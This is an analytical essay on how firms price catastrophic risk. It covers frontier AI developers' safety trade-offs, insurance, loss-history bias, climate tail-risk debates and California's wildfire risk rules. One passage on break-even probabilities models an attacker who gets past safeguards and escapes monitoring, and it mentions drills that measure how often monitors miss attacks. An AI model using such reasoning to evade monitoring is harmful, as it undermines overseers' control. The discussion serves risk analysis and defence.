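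Anthropic told investors in its IPO filing that commercial goals and competitive pressure influence its safety decisions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the filing, and he takes the filing as a sign that it would not slow down on its own. He also reports that Anthropic's core business plan is to have its models help build better ones, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

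That expectation changes the investment calculation. A net present value calculation normally counts doing nothing as zero, but in a race, a developer that does nothing may lose customers it already has. If skipping the launch would cost the developer $30 million a year of existing business, the launch is worth $130 million a year to it instead of $100 million, but the expected harm to other people is the same.

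Ordinary shareholders have limited power over this trade-off. According to the cover of the prospectus, the members of a Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake, generally choose a majority of the board. The founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. This arrangement lets Anthropic's leaders accept a loss for the sake of safety more easily than most executives can, but it would also let the founders take a risk that shareholders disliked.

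### The six-week delay

A month after filing the prospectus, Anthropic did slow down on its own. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to safety projects, and IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026) reports that it postponed some product launches.

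Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research that would make later models more capable.

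The announcement gave the sacrifice in weeks and people. The cost in dollars is hard to infer because it depends on what the company's rivals do in the meantime. The launch example shows how much rivals' actions matter. Suppose the developer has a discount rate of 8% and can spend six weeks on safety work before launching. The table gives the smallest reduction in the yearly chance of disaster that would make the delay worthwhile.

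| What the delay costs | If the developer counts all the harm | If it counts only the $10 billion it could pay |
|---|---|---|
| Profits start six weeks later | 1% | 8% |
| Profits start six weeks later and are 10% lower forever | 21% | No cut is enough |

If rivals make no gains while a developer waits, waiting costs so little that almost any improvement in safety justifies it. But if rivals permanently take a tenth of the profits, a developer that counts only its own losses would not wait even for safety work that removed the danger entirely. The delay therefore suggests that Anthropic expects to lose little to rivals or that it counts harm beyond what it would have to pay, but we can't tell which from the delay alone.

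Anthropic also has commercial reasons to wait. Stolen weights would hurt its business, and chips that aren't training a new model can serve paying customers. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits join because of the company's responsible practices, which competitors then copy. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a good part of its lead for its mission. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the delay came shortly after Anthropic's initial public offering, which raised a record $81 billion. A company that has just raised so much can afford to wait more easily than one that is running out of money.

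The same mix of motives makes an earlier case hard to interpret. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from general release, the first time it had publicly called one of its models too dangerous to release widely. Fortune (2026) suggested that the decision could benefit the company in the long run, as Anthropic was reportedly preparing to sell shares at the time.

Anthropic made a clearer sacrifice in a dispute with the Pentagon, when it refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said in February that he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic is still fighting the designation in court and has warned investors that customers may delay purchases or stay away.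 Anthropic kept to its limit even though it lost business, as a company should when a limit isn't part of its cost-benefit calculation. But the limit was on what customers may do with a model, so it doesn't show what Anthropic would give up to avoid an accident.

### How much goes to safety?

A developer's safety budget would be a useful clue to how seriously it takes the risk. If a company spent $18 million a year on preventing a disaster, that would show it valued prevention at that much. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing the risks of AI and informing the public about them, but that phrase could mean anything from 5% to 50%.

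Assuming that each of the 100 transferred employees costs Anthropic $2 million a year, the transfer is worth roughly $200 million a year. That is about 0.3% of Anthropic's annual revenue, which is about $67 billion at the third quarter's rate. Total safety spending must be higher, because these employees are in addition to the existing safety staff.

Headcount also leaves out computing, the larger expense. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes. One percent of that is $89 million, nearly as much as the 100 employees would cost over the same six months. A developer could announce a large transfer of staff and still give them too few chips to do much work.

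Even an exact figure for safety spending would be hard to interpret, because safety and commercial work overlap. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something harmful, but also easier to sell. A company could honestly count that work as safety spending even though it would have paid for it anyway. The most informative figure would be how much a developer spends on safety work that brings in no customers.

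### What deployers worry about

Companies that use AI mostly worry about ordinary failures. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports a survey of 1,250 companies by the insurance broker Gallagher. In it, 57% named AI errors, misinformation and hallucinations as a key risk, more than any other concern. Legal and reputational risks followed at 56%, and data protection and privacy at 55%. Gallagher earns its money from insurance, so it benefits if companies feel exposed. The results also show only what companies consider a risk, and those that named hallucinations may not have set aside any money for them.

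Gallagher Re, working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the insurer Testudo, counted more than 700 American lawsuits over generative AI between 2020 and 2025. Patent claims made up 11.9% of them, copyright claims 11.2%, and personal injury claims tied to privacy violations and misuse of data 10.2%. The number of lawsuits is growing fast but is still small for a six-year period, so a deployer could reasonably treat them as an ordinary legal cost.

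Businesses that deploy AI may bear more of the cost of its mistakes than they expect. Gallagher Re found that courts and regulators generally treat AI as a tool and hold the business that uses it responsible. The companies that sell AI typically limit their liability to 12 months of fees and don't guarantee that the system will perform well. If a business pays $120,000 a year for a system that causes a $5 million loss, it can recover at most $120,000 from the seller, or 2.4% of the loss. The business should therefore include nearly all of its expected losses when deciding whether to adopt the system, but it knows much less than the seller about how the model was trained.

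Customers can't easily rely on insurance either. Policies for technology errors are mainly for companies that supply AI tools, not for their customers, and CSIS has warned that the new exclusions in general liability policies could slow the adoption of AI. The figures on growing use described earlier end before the exclusions took effect, so they can't show whether this has happened. A business that expects small losses might well use AI without cover, but a hospital or a bank has more reason to wait, because one mistake can be very expensive.

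A deployer's own calculation matters much less for a true catastrophe. One business out of thousands that use the same model adds little to the chance of disaster, and it can't fix a fault in the model. The developer can do more to cause or prevent a disaster, so its decision most needs to account for the risk.

### A sensible answer, or a way to avoid stating the cost?

The best argument for thresholds is that a developer can test what a model can do, but can only guess the yearly chance of a disaster. A guess is also easy to skew toward the answer managers want, while it is harder to argue that a model can't help build a weapon after testers have watched it do so.

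In his November essay, Amodei gives another reason to distrust a single probability. He argues that building AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds, because the risk depends on how developers train, test and protect their models. He is right, but that is not a good reason to avoid pricing the risk. The chance of a fire also depends on the owner's choices, and insurers charge less for a building with sprinklers. A price would be most useful to a developer if it fell when the developer added a safeguard.

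Thresholds are a poor way to price risk. Once a developer has "sufficiently minimized" a risk, it has met its commitment and gets no credit under the framework for reducing the risk further. Small risks can also add up. If a committee accepts a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of disaster from each of ten models, and the risks are independent, the company's total yearly risk is about 1 in 100. A budget that charged for each model's expected harm would show the total.

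Deciding that a risk is acceptable also requires some view of what makes it worth taking. A developer that launches a model has judged the remaining danger small enough, and one that drops a promise to pause because of its competitors has judged the promise too expensive or too ineffective. Thresholds let developers make these judgments without stating them. They may not have chosen thresholds for this reason, since the difficulty of estimating the odds would be enough to explain the choice.

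Uncertainty about the odds of a catastrophe is a much weaker excuse for leaving out the cost of safety, because a developer knows far more about that cost than about the harm a catastrophe would do. It could publish the revenue it expects to lose from a delay, the computing power it reserves for safety work, and the products it has held back. Outsiders could then work out how much harm these measures would have to prevent to justify the expense, and see whether the company gives up more as its models become more dangerous.

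## Does the demand for numbers lead firms to neglect risks without a loss history?

A developer can estimate the revenue it would lose from a six-week delay, but it has no agreed figure for the disaster that the delay might prevent, so it may count the disaster as zero. The concern is that when firms justify investments with numbers, the lack of a number for harms that have never happened leads them to give those harms too little weight, and that they do this much more often than they give them too much.

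A firm can also neglect a harm because other people would bear it, as the developer in the launch example does even though it knows the odds exactly. Cases where the decision-maker bears the loss are therefore better evidence for the claim. Many bad decisions would not by themselves show systematic neglect, because half of all firms might ignore rare disasters while the other half turn down safe projects out of fear.

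### What ten quiet years can prove

Suppose the developer has run its model for ten years without a disaster. The simplest estimate of the yearly chance is the number of disasters divided by the number of years, which is zero. But a clean record is likely under very different levels of risk:

| Yearly chance of disaster | Chance of ten years without one | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.9% | $5 million |
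| 0.1% | 99.0% | $50 million |
| 1% | 90.4% | $500 million |
| 10% | 34.9% | $5 billion |

The launch earns $100 million a year, so it is worth making in the first two rows and not in the last two. The developer can hardly use the record to distinguish the first row from the third. If it initially thought 0.01% and 1% were equally likely, ten years without a catastrophe should raise its confidence in the lower figure only from 50% to 52.5%, and should reduce its estimate of the expected harm from about $253 million a year to $240 million.

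By the usual 95% standard, ten years without a disaster rule out only a yearly chance above about 26%. Ruling out anything above 1 in 1,000 would take almost 3,000 such years. Another textbook method, Laplace's rule of succession, adds two imaginary years to the record, one with a disaster and one without. It puts the yearly chance at 1 in 12 and the expected harm at about $4.2 billion, which is far too high for almost any product, while an estimate of zero is too low for this one. Both estimates come from the same ten years, so the answer depends almost entirely on what the analyst assumed beforehand.

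Surveying other companies can be even less informative. A developer with $10 billion to lose would not survive a $50 billion disaster, so no such developer still in business has had one, whether the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10.

A company that takes its risk figures from its own accounts will get zero for every disaster it has not yet had, a figure no competent statistician would report. The Basel Committee's discount for banks without recorded losses is a milder version of this mistake.

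### Why most loss records look too good

A record of smaller losses doesn't solve the problem if the losses are heavy-tailed. Suppose a firm's losses follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent (α) of 1.1 and a minimum of $1 million. The average loss is $11 million, but the median is only about $1.9 million.

Half of the $11 million average comes from losses of more than about $1 billion, and only one loss in 2,048 is that large. A firm with 100 recorded losses therefore has about a 95% chance of having none that large. Firms with none will record an average loss of about $5.5 million, half the true figure.

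The other 5% of firms tend to make the opposite mistake. A single $1 billion loss among 100 losses adds $10 million to the recorded average, which usually pushes it well above $11 million. If we averaged the records of a great many firms, the low and high figures would cancel out, so an insurer that collected all the records could get close to the right answer. But most firms that relied on their own records would set aside too little, and in that sense the bias is systematic.

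### Learning the odds from experience

Managers often judge the risk of a launch from their impression of past launches, and rarely calculate an average from a list of losses. After years of launches that went well, they tend to think launches are safe. Psychologists have compared impressions formed this way with the judgments of people who are told the odds.

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) reports an experiment in which 100 students in Israel chose between pairs of options for small amounts of real money. Half read the possible outcomes and their odds on a screen. The others saw two buttons with no description. Each click drew an outcome at random, and they could click as often as they liked before making the choice that counted.

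One pair offered a sure loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who had read the odds, 64% took the sure loss, compared with 28% of those who had clicked. Across six such pairs, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. All six differences were in the direction we would expect if the clickers gave the rare outcome less weight, although one could easily have been due to chance.

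The students who clicked drew a median of only 15 outcomes per pair, about seven from each button, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its odds implied. Chance alone explains part of this shortfall. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from an option with a 10% chance of a rare outcome, about 392 will see it fewer than the expected two times, 285 will see it exactly twice, and 323 will see it more often. The imbalance is much larger for a disaster as rare as the one in the launch example, which most firms would never see.

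Hertwig and colleagues compare a parent who reads that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a common vaccination with a doctor who has vaccinated many children without seeing a seizure. An executive who has launched twenty products without a disaster is much like the doctor.

Critics replied that the students had simply judged by the samples they saw, which happened to contain too few rare outcomes, and hadn't underweighted anything. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, attribute this objection to Fox and Hadar but argue that unlucky samples don't fully explain the effect. Experiments with repeated choices also suggest this. In one, people chose repeatedly between a sure loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, and saw the result each time. At first they preferred the sure loss, as people who read the odds tend to do, but within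 five rounds they preferred the gamble.

The disagreement affects what a firm should do. If managers are only misled by short records, telling them the odds should be enough. But if a few rounds without a loss can also make people give less weight to odds they have read, a risk report that a committee sees once, at the launch, will probably lose its effect long before any disaster.

These experiments used students and tiny stakes, and the outcomes counted as rare were still fairly likely. A 10% chance is a hundred times the yearly chance of disaster in the launch example. Companies also employ people to consider risks that haven't yet caused a loss. The results make it likely that managers who judge by experience neglect such risks, but we can't use them to estimate the size of the effect at a real company.

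### A cost described in words

Business cases usually give the profit as a number but may describe a rare harm only in words. In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) ran 21 experiments with more than 23,000 people to test how such a difference affects choices.

In one experiment, people chose between two hotels, one with a better rating and a higher price. Half of them saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols. The others saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars. When the ratings were numbers, 51.6% of people chose the better-rated hotel, but only 33.0% did when the prices were numbers. Numbers had the same effect when people chose whom to promote, which public works project to build and which charity should get a real donation.

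People who felt more comfortable with numbers were more easily swayed by them, regardless of their actual numerical skill, so finance staff may be especially susceptible. People did not infer that an attribute was more important because it was given as a number. In a choice between restaurants, about as many said cost was the more important attribute when cost was given as a number (72.4%) as when travel time was (76.4%).

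If investment committees behave the same way, they will give "$100 million a year" too much weight relative to "a remote possibility of severe harm", even when every member has read both. The problem may be worse in real business cases, because participants in these experiments always saw both attributes. A business case may not mention the harm, which has the same effect on the total as estimating it at zero.

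Chang and colleagues studied individuals, so their results don't prove that committees do this. A direct test would compare internal business cases for similar projects, some with a figure for the rare harm and some without, but companies rarely release these documents. Evidence from insurance is a partial substitute. Insurers specialize in risk and bear the losses they fail to price, yet they overlooked terrorism before 2001 and lockdowns before 2020, so a software company could overlook a risk too.

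However, terrorism did have a loss history, and insurers still did not set a price. Trout reviews research showing that people underinsure against rare, severe losses, including floods, which are well documented. Trout also cites research finding that companies with thin profits have less safe products or more workplace injuries, and companies have plenty of data on those injuries. So firms can neglect a risk because it is rare or because they are short of money, even when they could easily quantify it.

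According to the review, older firms in industries that have already had catastrophes tend to manage such risks better. This does support the claim, but only modestly, because while these firms may have learned from the losses, they may also be richer and have more to protect.

### When people count too much

The students who read the odds show the opposite tendency. Most of them accepted a sure loss to avoid a gamble that was almost as good on average. People who read about a small probability often choose as if it were larger. In an older study that Hertwig and colleagues cite, only 20% of people chose an 80% chance of $4 over a sure $3, although the gamble was worth $3.20 on average. When people learned about the same two options by choosing between them repeatedly, they chose the gamble 63% of the time.

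Trout reports that people seem to either round very small probabilities down to zero or greatly overweight them, and that worry makes people more likely to take notice. Giving a committee a number can therefore make it more cautious than the number warrants. A 0.1% chance of disaster from the launch might get no discussion at one company and stop the project at another.

Insurers mostly err on the side of caution once they have noticed a risk. In the experiments described earlier, they asked for more money when the odds were uncertain. Competition gives them a good reason to be cautious. Suppose a policy will cost its insurer $1 million a year, and five insurers estimate that cost at $0.6, $0.8, $1.0, $1.2 and $1.4 million. The estimates are right on average, but the customer buys from the cheapest insurer, which loses money unless it charges about 67% more than its own estimate. Economists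 call this the winner's curse. The more the estimates differ, the more an insurer must add, and Trout notes that surviving insurers seem to have learned to do so.

The same process can work in the opposite direction inside a company. Suppose five teams propose launches that are all as dangerous as the one in the example, and estimate the expected harm at $10, $30, $50, $70 and $90 million a year. If the committee has money for one launch and everything else is equal, it will choose the one with the $10 million estimate. It will expect a net gain of $90 million a year after counting the harm, when the true expected gain is $50 million. The approved project looks safer than it is, even though every team included the harm and estimated it honestly. The error is largest where estimates differ most, which is where nobody has a loss history.

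Insurers learn about the winner's curse by losing money on policies they priced too low, but the committee would probably not learn this from the launch.

### Who has to make the case?

A possible explanation for these opposite errors is the burden of proof. An executive who proposes a project and doesn't have to prove that it is safe can leave a harm without a number at zero. An underwriter who has to justify selling cover for the same harm will assume something close to the worst case. If this is right, the same people should switch from one error to the other when the burden moves. Several cases from earlier sections can test the idea:

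| Case | What had to be justified | How decision-makers treated the risk | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism cover before September 2001 | Nothing, since standard policies included it | Charged nothing | Yes |
| Terrorism cover just afterwards | Selling any cover at all | Excluded it or charged far more | Yes, but insurers had also lost capital |
| Property insurance before COVID-19 | Nothing, since few had thought of lockdowns | Charged close to nothing | Yes |
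| AI under older liability policies | Nothing, since cover was silent | Charged nothing | Yes |
| AI in policies with the 2026 exclusions | Continuing to cover it | Excluded it | Yes |
| First commercial nuclear reactors | Building without insurance | Largely refused to build | Only partly |

AI gives a cleaner comparison than terrorism because no disaster comparable to the September 11 attacks occurred between silent AI coverage and the exclusions of 2026. The attacks shifted the burden of justification, but they also changed insurers' estimates and used up their capital. Lawsuits over AI had been growing, but much of what changed was that insurers had begun to ask whether they meant to cover it.

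Nuclear reactors fit this pattern less well. Reactor accidents had almost no loss history, so if firms neglect such risks, the electricity companies proposing the reactors would have counted the risk as zero. But they refused to build, because an accident could have ruined them and everyone knew that nuclear energy was dangerous. A firm can take an unmeasured risk seriously if the danger is vivid and the firm itself would bear the loss.

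The effect of the burden of proof is also hard to separate from self-interest. The executive gains if the launch goes ahead, whereas the insurer earns only a premium and must pay if there is a disaster. Britain's workplace safety regulator sells neither products nor insurance, yet it admits that its limits can rest on unrealistic worst cases. That suggests the burden of proof matters even without a profit motive, although officials also have a reason to be cautious, because people will blame them for an accident.

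Life insurers priced pandemics much better than property insurers did, perhaps partly because regulators' demand for numbers made them account for this rare disaster. European insurers must show with 99.5% confidence that they could survive a year, and a life insurer can't do that without an estimate for epidemics.

The demand for numbers can lead firms to neglect risks without a loss history if a project can go ahead without a number, because the harm then tends to count as zero. If the missing number stops the project, managers will either find one or treat the harm as unacceptable.

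### Can a model of catastrophe mislead?

When a risk has no loss history, a company could use a figure from a model instead. In a debate about extreme climate change, the economists Martin Weitzman and Robert Pindyck disagreed about whether that helps.

Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that uncertainty about the shape of a risk makes extreme outcomes more likely. Suppose warming follows a bell curve centered on 3°C with a standard deviation of 2°C. The chance of more than 9°C is about 0.13%. If we instead think the standard deviation is equally likely to be 1°C or 3°C, the chance rises to 1.1%, more than eight times as high. Past data can't resolve this uncertainty because they contain few or no extremes.

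An extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one, and in a formula economists often use, its value grows without limit as people approach destitution. If severe warming could make everyone destitute and isn't rare enough, the expected benefit of preventing it is infinite, which implies that society should give up nearly all its income to prevent even a little warming. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

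Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, objected that an extra dollar has a finite value even to a starving person. He compared two probability curves for warming in a simple model. In this model, warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of today's level and makes an extra dollar worth (1 + T)² times as much as today. The first three rows below are his, and the others follow from his formulas.

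| | Thin-tailed curve | Fat-tailed curve |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least 4.5°C | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| Chance of at least 10°C | 0.67% | 4.1% |
| Chance of at least 20°C | 0.0045% | 1.7% |
| Expected value of a dollar if it stops rising at 6°C | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| Expected value of a dollar if it stops rising at 15°C | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| Expected value of a dollar if it never stops rising | 13.0 | Infinite |

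With any cap on losses, the expected value is finite. If losses are capped at their 6°C level, the case for preventing warming is even stronger under the thin-tailed curve than under the fat-tailed one, because the thin-tailed curve has a higher chance of moderate warming and 20°C counts as no worse than 6°C.

Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, replied that infinity was "a side show". A cap removes the infinity, but the answer then depends on where the economist puts the cap, and nobody knows where it belongs. In the last column of the table, a choice that looks like a technical detail nearly doubles the result, from 9 to 17, which supports his argument.

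He also showed how a model can include a catastrophe but give it little weight. A leading climate model put the damage from 10°C of warming at 19% of world output. Spread over two centuries, that amounts to yearly growth of 1.9% instead of 2%. Under Pindyck's simple formula, people lose 91% of their consumption at the same temperature. A reader who saw only the climate model's final result would also not know that, according to Weitzman, the 19% came from a formula whose author never meant it for such high temperatures.

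Pindyck later criticized such models much more harshly, arguing in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2015) that they give an illusion of precision and let modelers get almost any result they want. One well-known study put the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide at $11 and another implied more than $200, mainly because they used different discount rates. He argues that running thousands of simulations doesn't help if their input probabilities are guesses.

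Pindyck would instead ask experts for a few catastrophic outcomes and their odds. His example has a 20% chance that output falls by 10%, a 10% chance that it falls by 30%, and a 5% chance that it falls by half, for an expected loss of 7.5% of output. Pindyck admits that these odds are also guesses, but anyone can see and dispute them. In a large model, the guess that determines the result may be hard to find because it is one equation among hundreds.

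Both economists thought that the chance of catastrophe should drive the decision and that standard models hardly account for it. Weitzman still called cost-benefit analysis "indispensable" for organizing information, provided that economists show how the answer changes under many different assumptions about the extremes. The two disagreed mainly over whether elaborate models are worth using at all.

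For a company, I expect what the committee sees to matter more than the size of the model. A model that puts the launch's expected harm at $5 million a year meets the demand for a number, and the committee will probably move on. A blank line might have led someone to ask about the harm. If the committee sees that the harm could be anywhere from $5 million to $500 million, depending on an assumption that nobody can check, it learns that the decision rests on that assumption.

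Assuming the worst case for every risk doesn't work either. Pindyck imagines twelve catastrophes, each of which society would pay 10% of its income to avoid if it were the only one. Paying that much for all twelve would take 120% of income. A company that assumed the worst about every harm it could imagine would also run out of money, and would have no way to decide which safeguards to buy first.

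### How systematic is the neglect?

Firms that estimate disasters from their own records systematically neglect risks without a loss history, because their estimate is zero for every disaster they haven't had, whatever the true risk. It is reasonable to conclude the same about managers who judge by experience and committees that compare a profit in dollars with a harm described in words, but this is less certain because the evidence comes from experiments with individuals.

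The claim is too strong as a statement about firms in general. Insurers that notice a new risk often charge too much or refuse to cover it, and electricity companies would not build reactors that had never had an accident. The claim also overstates how much the demand for numbers contributes to neglect. Rules that required a figure for pandemics made life insurers better prepared, and firms neglect some risks for which they have plenty of data.

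The evidence better supports the narrower claim that firms tend to neglect a risk without a loss history when they can approve a project without estimating that risk, especially if other people would bear most of the loss. Frontier developers' budgets seem to meet both conditions, since their published frameworks require no deduction for expected harm. The tests and safeguards in those frameworks can make up for this omission, but only if a bad test result can stop a profitable launch in practice.

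## How can a firm decide when it cannot trust the probability?

A committee without a trustworthy probability of disaster still has to approve or reject the launch. It can work out how likely the disaster would have to be to change the decision, or charge every dangerous project a sum the company simply chose. It can also rank its safety spending by a fixed rule, as California requires its electric utilities to do, or set a limit and launch in small steps.

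### How likely would the disaster have to be?

The break-even probability is the yearly chance of disaster at which a project stops being worthwhile:

Break-even probability = yearly profit / cost of the disaster

For the invented launch, the threshold is $100 million / $50 billion, or 0.2% a year, so the committee only needs to know whether the annual probability is below 1 in 500. If the developer counts only the $10 billion it could lose itself, the threshold rises to 1%.

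The developer would still struggle to show that the yearly chance of a disaster is below the break-even figure of 0.2%, or 1 in 500. Showing this at the usual 95% standard would take about 1,500 years without a disaster. The earlier three-step estimate, in which an attacker gets past the safeguards, has the means and escapes detection, put the chance between 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 125, a range that includes the break-even figure. But the developer can use that figure to decide what to work on. If each of the first two steps could be as likely as 20%, the attacker's chance of escaping detection must be no more than 5%, because 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.05 is 0.2%. The developer can run drills to see how often its monitors miss an attack, though the calculation would understate the risk if the attackers who succeed at the first two steps are also the best at hiding.

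Break-even figures are more useful for safeguards. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million a year and halves the chance of disaster. It pays for itself if the chance without it is above 1 in 5,000, and launching with it is worthwhile until that chance reaches about 1 in 260. Between those two figures, the best choice is to buy the safeguard and launch. Two experts who put the risk at 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 400 don't need to settle their disagreement, because both estimates lead to that choice.

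The method still needs a cost for the disaster, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Cost of the disaster | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|
| $20 billion | 1 in 200 |
| $50 billion | 1 in 500 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 10,000 |
| $20 trillion | 1 in 200,000 |

A manager who wants approval can assume a smaller disaster or forecast a larger profit. Doubling the profit forecast doubles the risk that the committee will accept, even if nobody discusses safety. The committee also has to decide in advance who bears the burden of proof, because neither side will probably be able to show whether the risk is above or below 1 in 500.

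### A charge set by policy

Many companies already count the harm from their greenhouse gas emissions as a project cost, even when nobody bills them for it. They do this with an internal carbon price, a sum added to the project's costs for each tonne emitted. Suppose a gas boiler would cost a factory $30,000 a year less than an electric heat pump but emit 1,000 tonnes a year more. A price of $50 a tonne would add $50,000 to the boiler's relative cost, making the heat pump $20,000 a year cheaper.

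Some companies use an internal carbon price only in their calculations when they compare projects. Others collect the money, as Microsoft has done since 2012 by charging its business units a carbon fee. CDP, a nonprofit that gathers companies' environmental data, counted 853 companies that used an internal carbon price in 2020 and another 1,159 that planned to start within two years.

Those counts are weak evidence that the price changes decisions, since a company can set it too low to matter. Companies that adopt one may also have planned to cut emissions anyway. In a rare controlled test in 2015 and 2016, Yale University charged some of its buildings $40 a tonne, and they used less energy than the comparison buildings. This is decent evidence that a charge affects heating and lighting, but weaker evidence that it affects large investments, where a manager may have much more to gain from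 going ahead.

A charge for AI risk would be harder to define than a carbon charge. Companies can calculate their carbon dioxide emissions from fuel bills and add them up, and a tonne does the same damage whoever emits it. AI risk has no such unit. If a developer charged its teams by computing power, a team that learned to train an equally dangerous model with half the computing power would pay half as much. A charge based on the number of users would be almost nothing for a dangerous model that was stolen and used by one thief.

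The most workable basis for a charge is probably the capability thresholds that developers already have. The board could charge $40 million a year for any model above a threshold, or $15 million if outside testers fail to get past its safeguards. The launch would earn $60 million after the $40 million charge, and its managers would have a reason to spend up to $25 million a year on better safeguards. They would also be more likely to keep the danger in mind after the launch than they would with a simple pass-or-fail test.

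The board would still have to pick the $40 million. For a $50 billion disaster, that sum implies a yearly chance of 1 in 1,250, so the board would be assuming a probability even if nobody stated it. Managers could lower their bill by using easier tests, or lobby for a charge so small that it never affects a decision. The board could check for this by asking which projects the charge has stopped or changed.

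Setting a charge is difficult even with data on past losses. *Wildfire Financial Risks for Utilities* (2025), a draft by the consultancy Brattle, considers whether regulators could let utilities' shareholders earn an extra return for bearing wildfire risk. It warns of extreme problems with measurement and moral hazard, and recommends treating the risk as a cost of providing electricity. This agrees with the earlier argument that firms should account for a disaster in a project's cash flows, not its discount rate.

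### California's wildfire rules

Power lines start some of California's worst fires. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which sets the prices that private utilities may charge, requires the large ones to justify their safety spending with a common method. CPUC's *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Refine the Risk-Based Decision-Making Framework* (2026) describes the steps:

1. The utility lists its risks and ranks them by the dollar value of the danger to people. It then works out a fuller value for the top 40%, including lost service and financial damage.
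2. For each risk it selects, it estimates how often the event will happen and what the consequences could be.
3. It divides its equipment into groups and calculates the risk to each group before and after a safety measure.
4. It divides the dollar value of the reduction by the cost of the measure, which gives a benefit-cost ratio.
5. It assembles the best set of measures for each of four budgets.

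CPUC's *Phase 4 Decision* (2025) sets the four budgets at 85%, 90%, 95% and 100% of what the utility expects its measures to cost. They show the regulator what customers would lose if it approved less money.

Utilities used to combine their risks into abstract scores. In 2022, CPUC's *Phase II Decision Adopting Modifications to the Risk-Based Decision-Making Framework* replaced these scores with standard dollar values for safety and reliability. Scores can rank measures, but utilities need dollar values to tell whether any of them is worth its cost.

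The rules also cover heavy-tailed losses. Since 2024, the CPUC has considered a truncated power law the best practice for modeling the worst wildfires, though a utility may use another method if it can justify the choice. A power law is a curve like the Pareto distribution, and "truncated" means it stops at some maximum loss. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) sets that maximum at $100 billion, about five times the losses from the 2018 Camp Fire, according to Mussey Grade Road Alliance (2026), a community group that takes part in the CPUC's cases. The group says that before PG&E and San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E) adopted power laws, around 2019 and 2020, their models severely underestimated rare, huge fires.

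The choice of maximum can greatly change the average loss. For a Pareto curve that starts at $1 million, moving the maximum from $100 billion to $1 trillion raises the average loss by only 20% if α is 1, but more than triples it if α is 0.5. PG&E has said that its choice of maximum may lead it to underestimate the risk. Mussey Grade Road Alliance suggests varying the maximum at random in the simulations, which would at least show how much the results depend on it.

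These models can draw on data from California's many fires of different sizes. Clifford Rechtschaffen, then a CPUC commissioner, explained that utilities must use data instead of expert judgment when data are available (Rechtschaffen, in *CPUC Commissioner*). When a utility has no data of its own, it must add expert judgment. An AI developer that followed the same rules would use expert judgment for nearly everything in the second step, and the ratio it calculated in the fourth step would be no more reliable than those guesses.

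### How much extra should a catastrophe count?

A utility may also count large losses at more than their expected value, using what the CPUC calls a risk scaling function. PG&E multiplies losses above $1 billion by 7.5. It took this figure from a catastrophe bond that investors bought in August 2018, a few months before the Camp Fire, to cover its wildfire losses.

The effect can decide which projects go ahead, as in this invented comparison of two ways to make a power line safer:

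| | Insulate the wires | Bury the line |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $8 million | $30 million |
| Expected losses avoided | $14 million | $20 million |
| Part of these from fires above $1 billion | $8 million | $12 million |
| Benefit-cost ratio without a multiplier | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Benefit-cost ratio with a multiplier of 7.5 | 8.3 | 3.3 |

The multiplier changes burying the line from a project that costs more than it saves into what looks like an excellent investment. Even the extra $22 million over the cost of insulation then seems worth spending.

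Mussey Grade Road Alliance argues that PG&E's multiplier reflects the return that a small group of catastrophe bond investors wanted, not how much PG&E's customers want to pay to avoid a fire. PG&E no longer buys such bonds, and an agreement with the CPUC bars it from doing so. The CPUC's safety staff had accepted the method, partly because they assumed that customers would pay for the bonds. The critics have the better argument. The average multiple on all new catastrophe bonds fell by more than half between 2023 and 2026 because investors had more money to place, and that is no reason to halve the value of preventing a fire.

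SDG&E's function is based on studies of how strongly people want to avoid accidents with many deaths, but the company also applies it to financial losses. The company's highest simulated loss was $211 billion, which the group calls implausible. Another state agency warned that the function could direct too much money to the most dangerous places, where cheaper measures would leave some of that money for other places.

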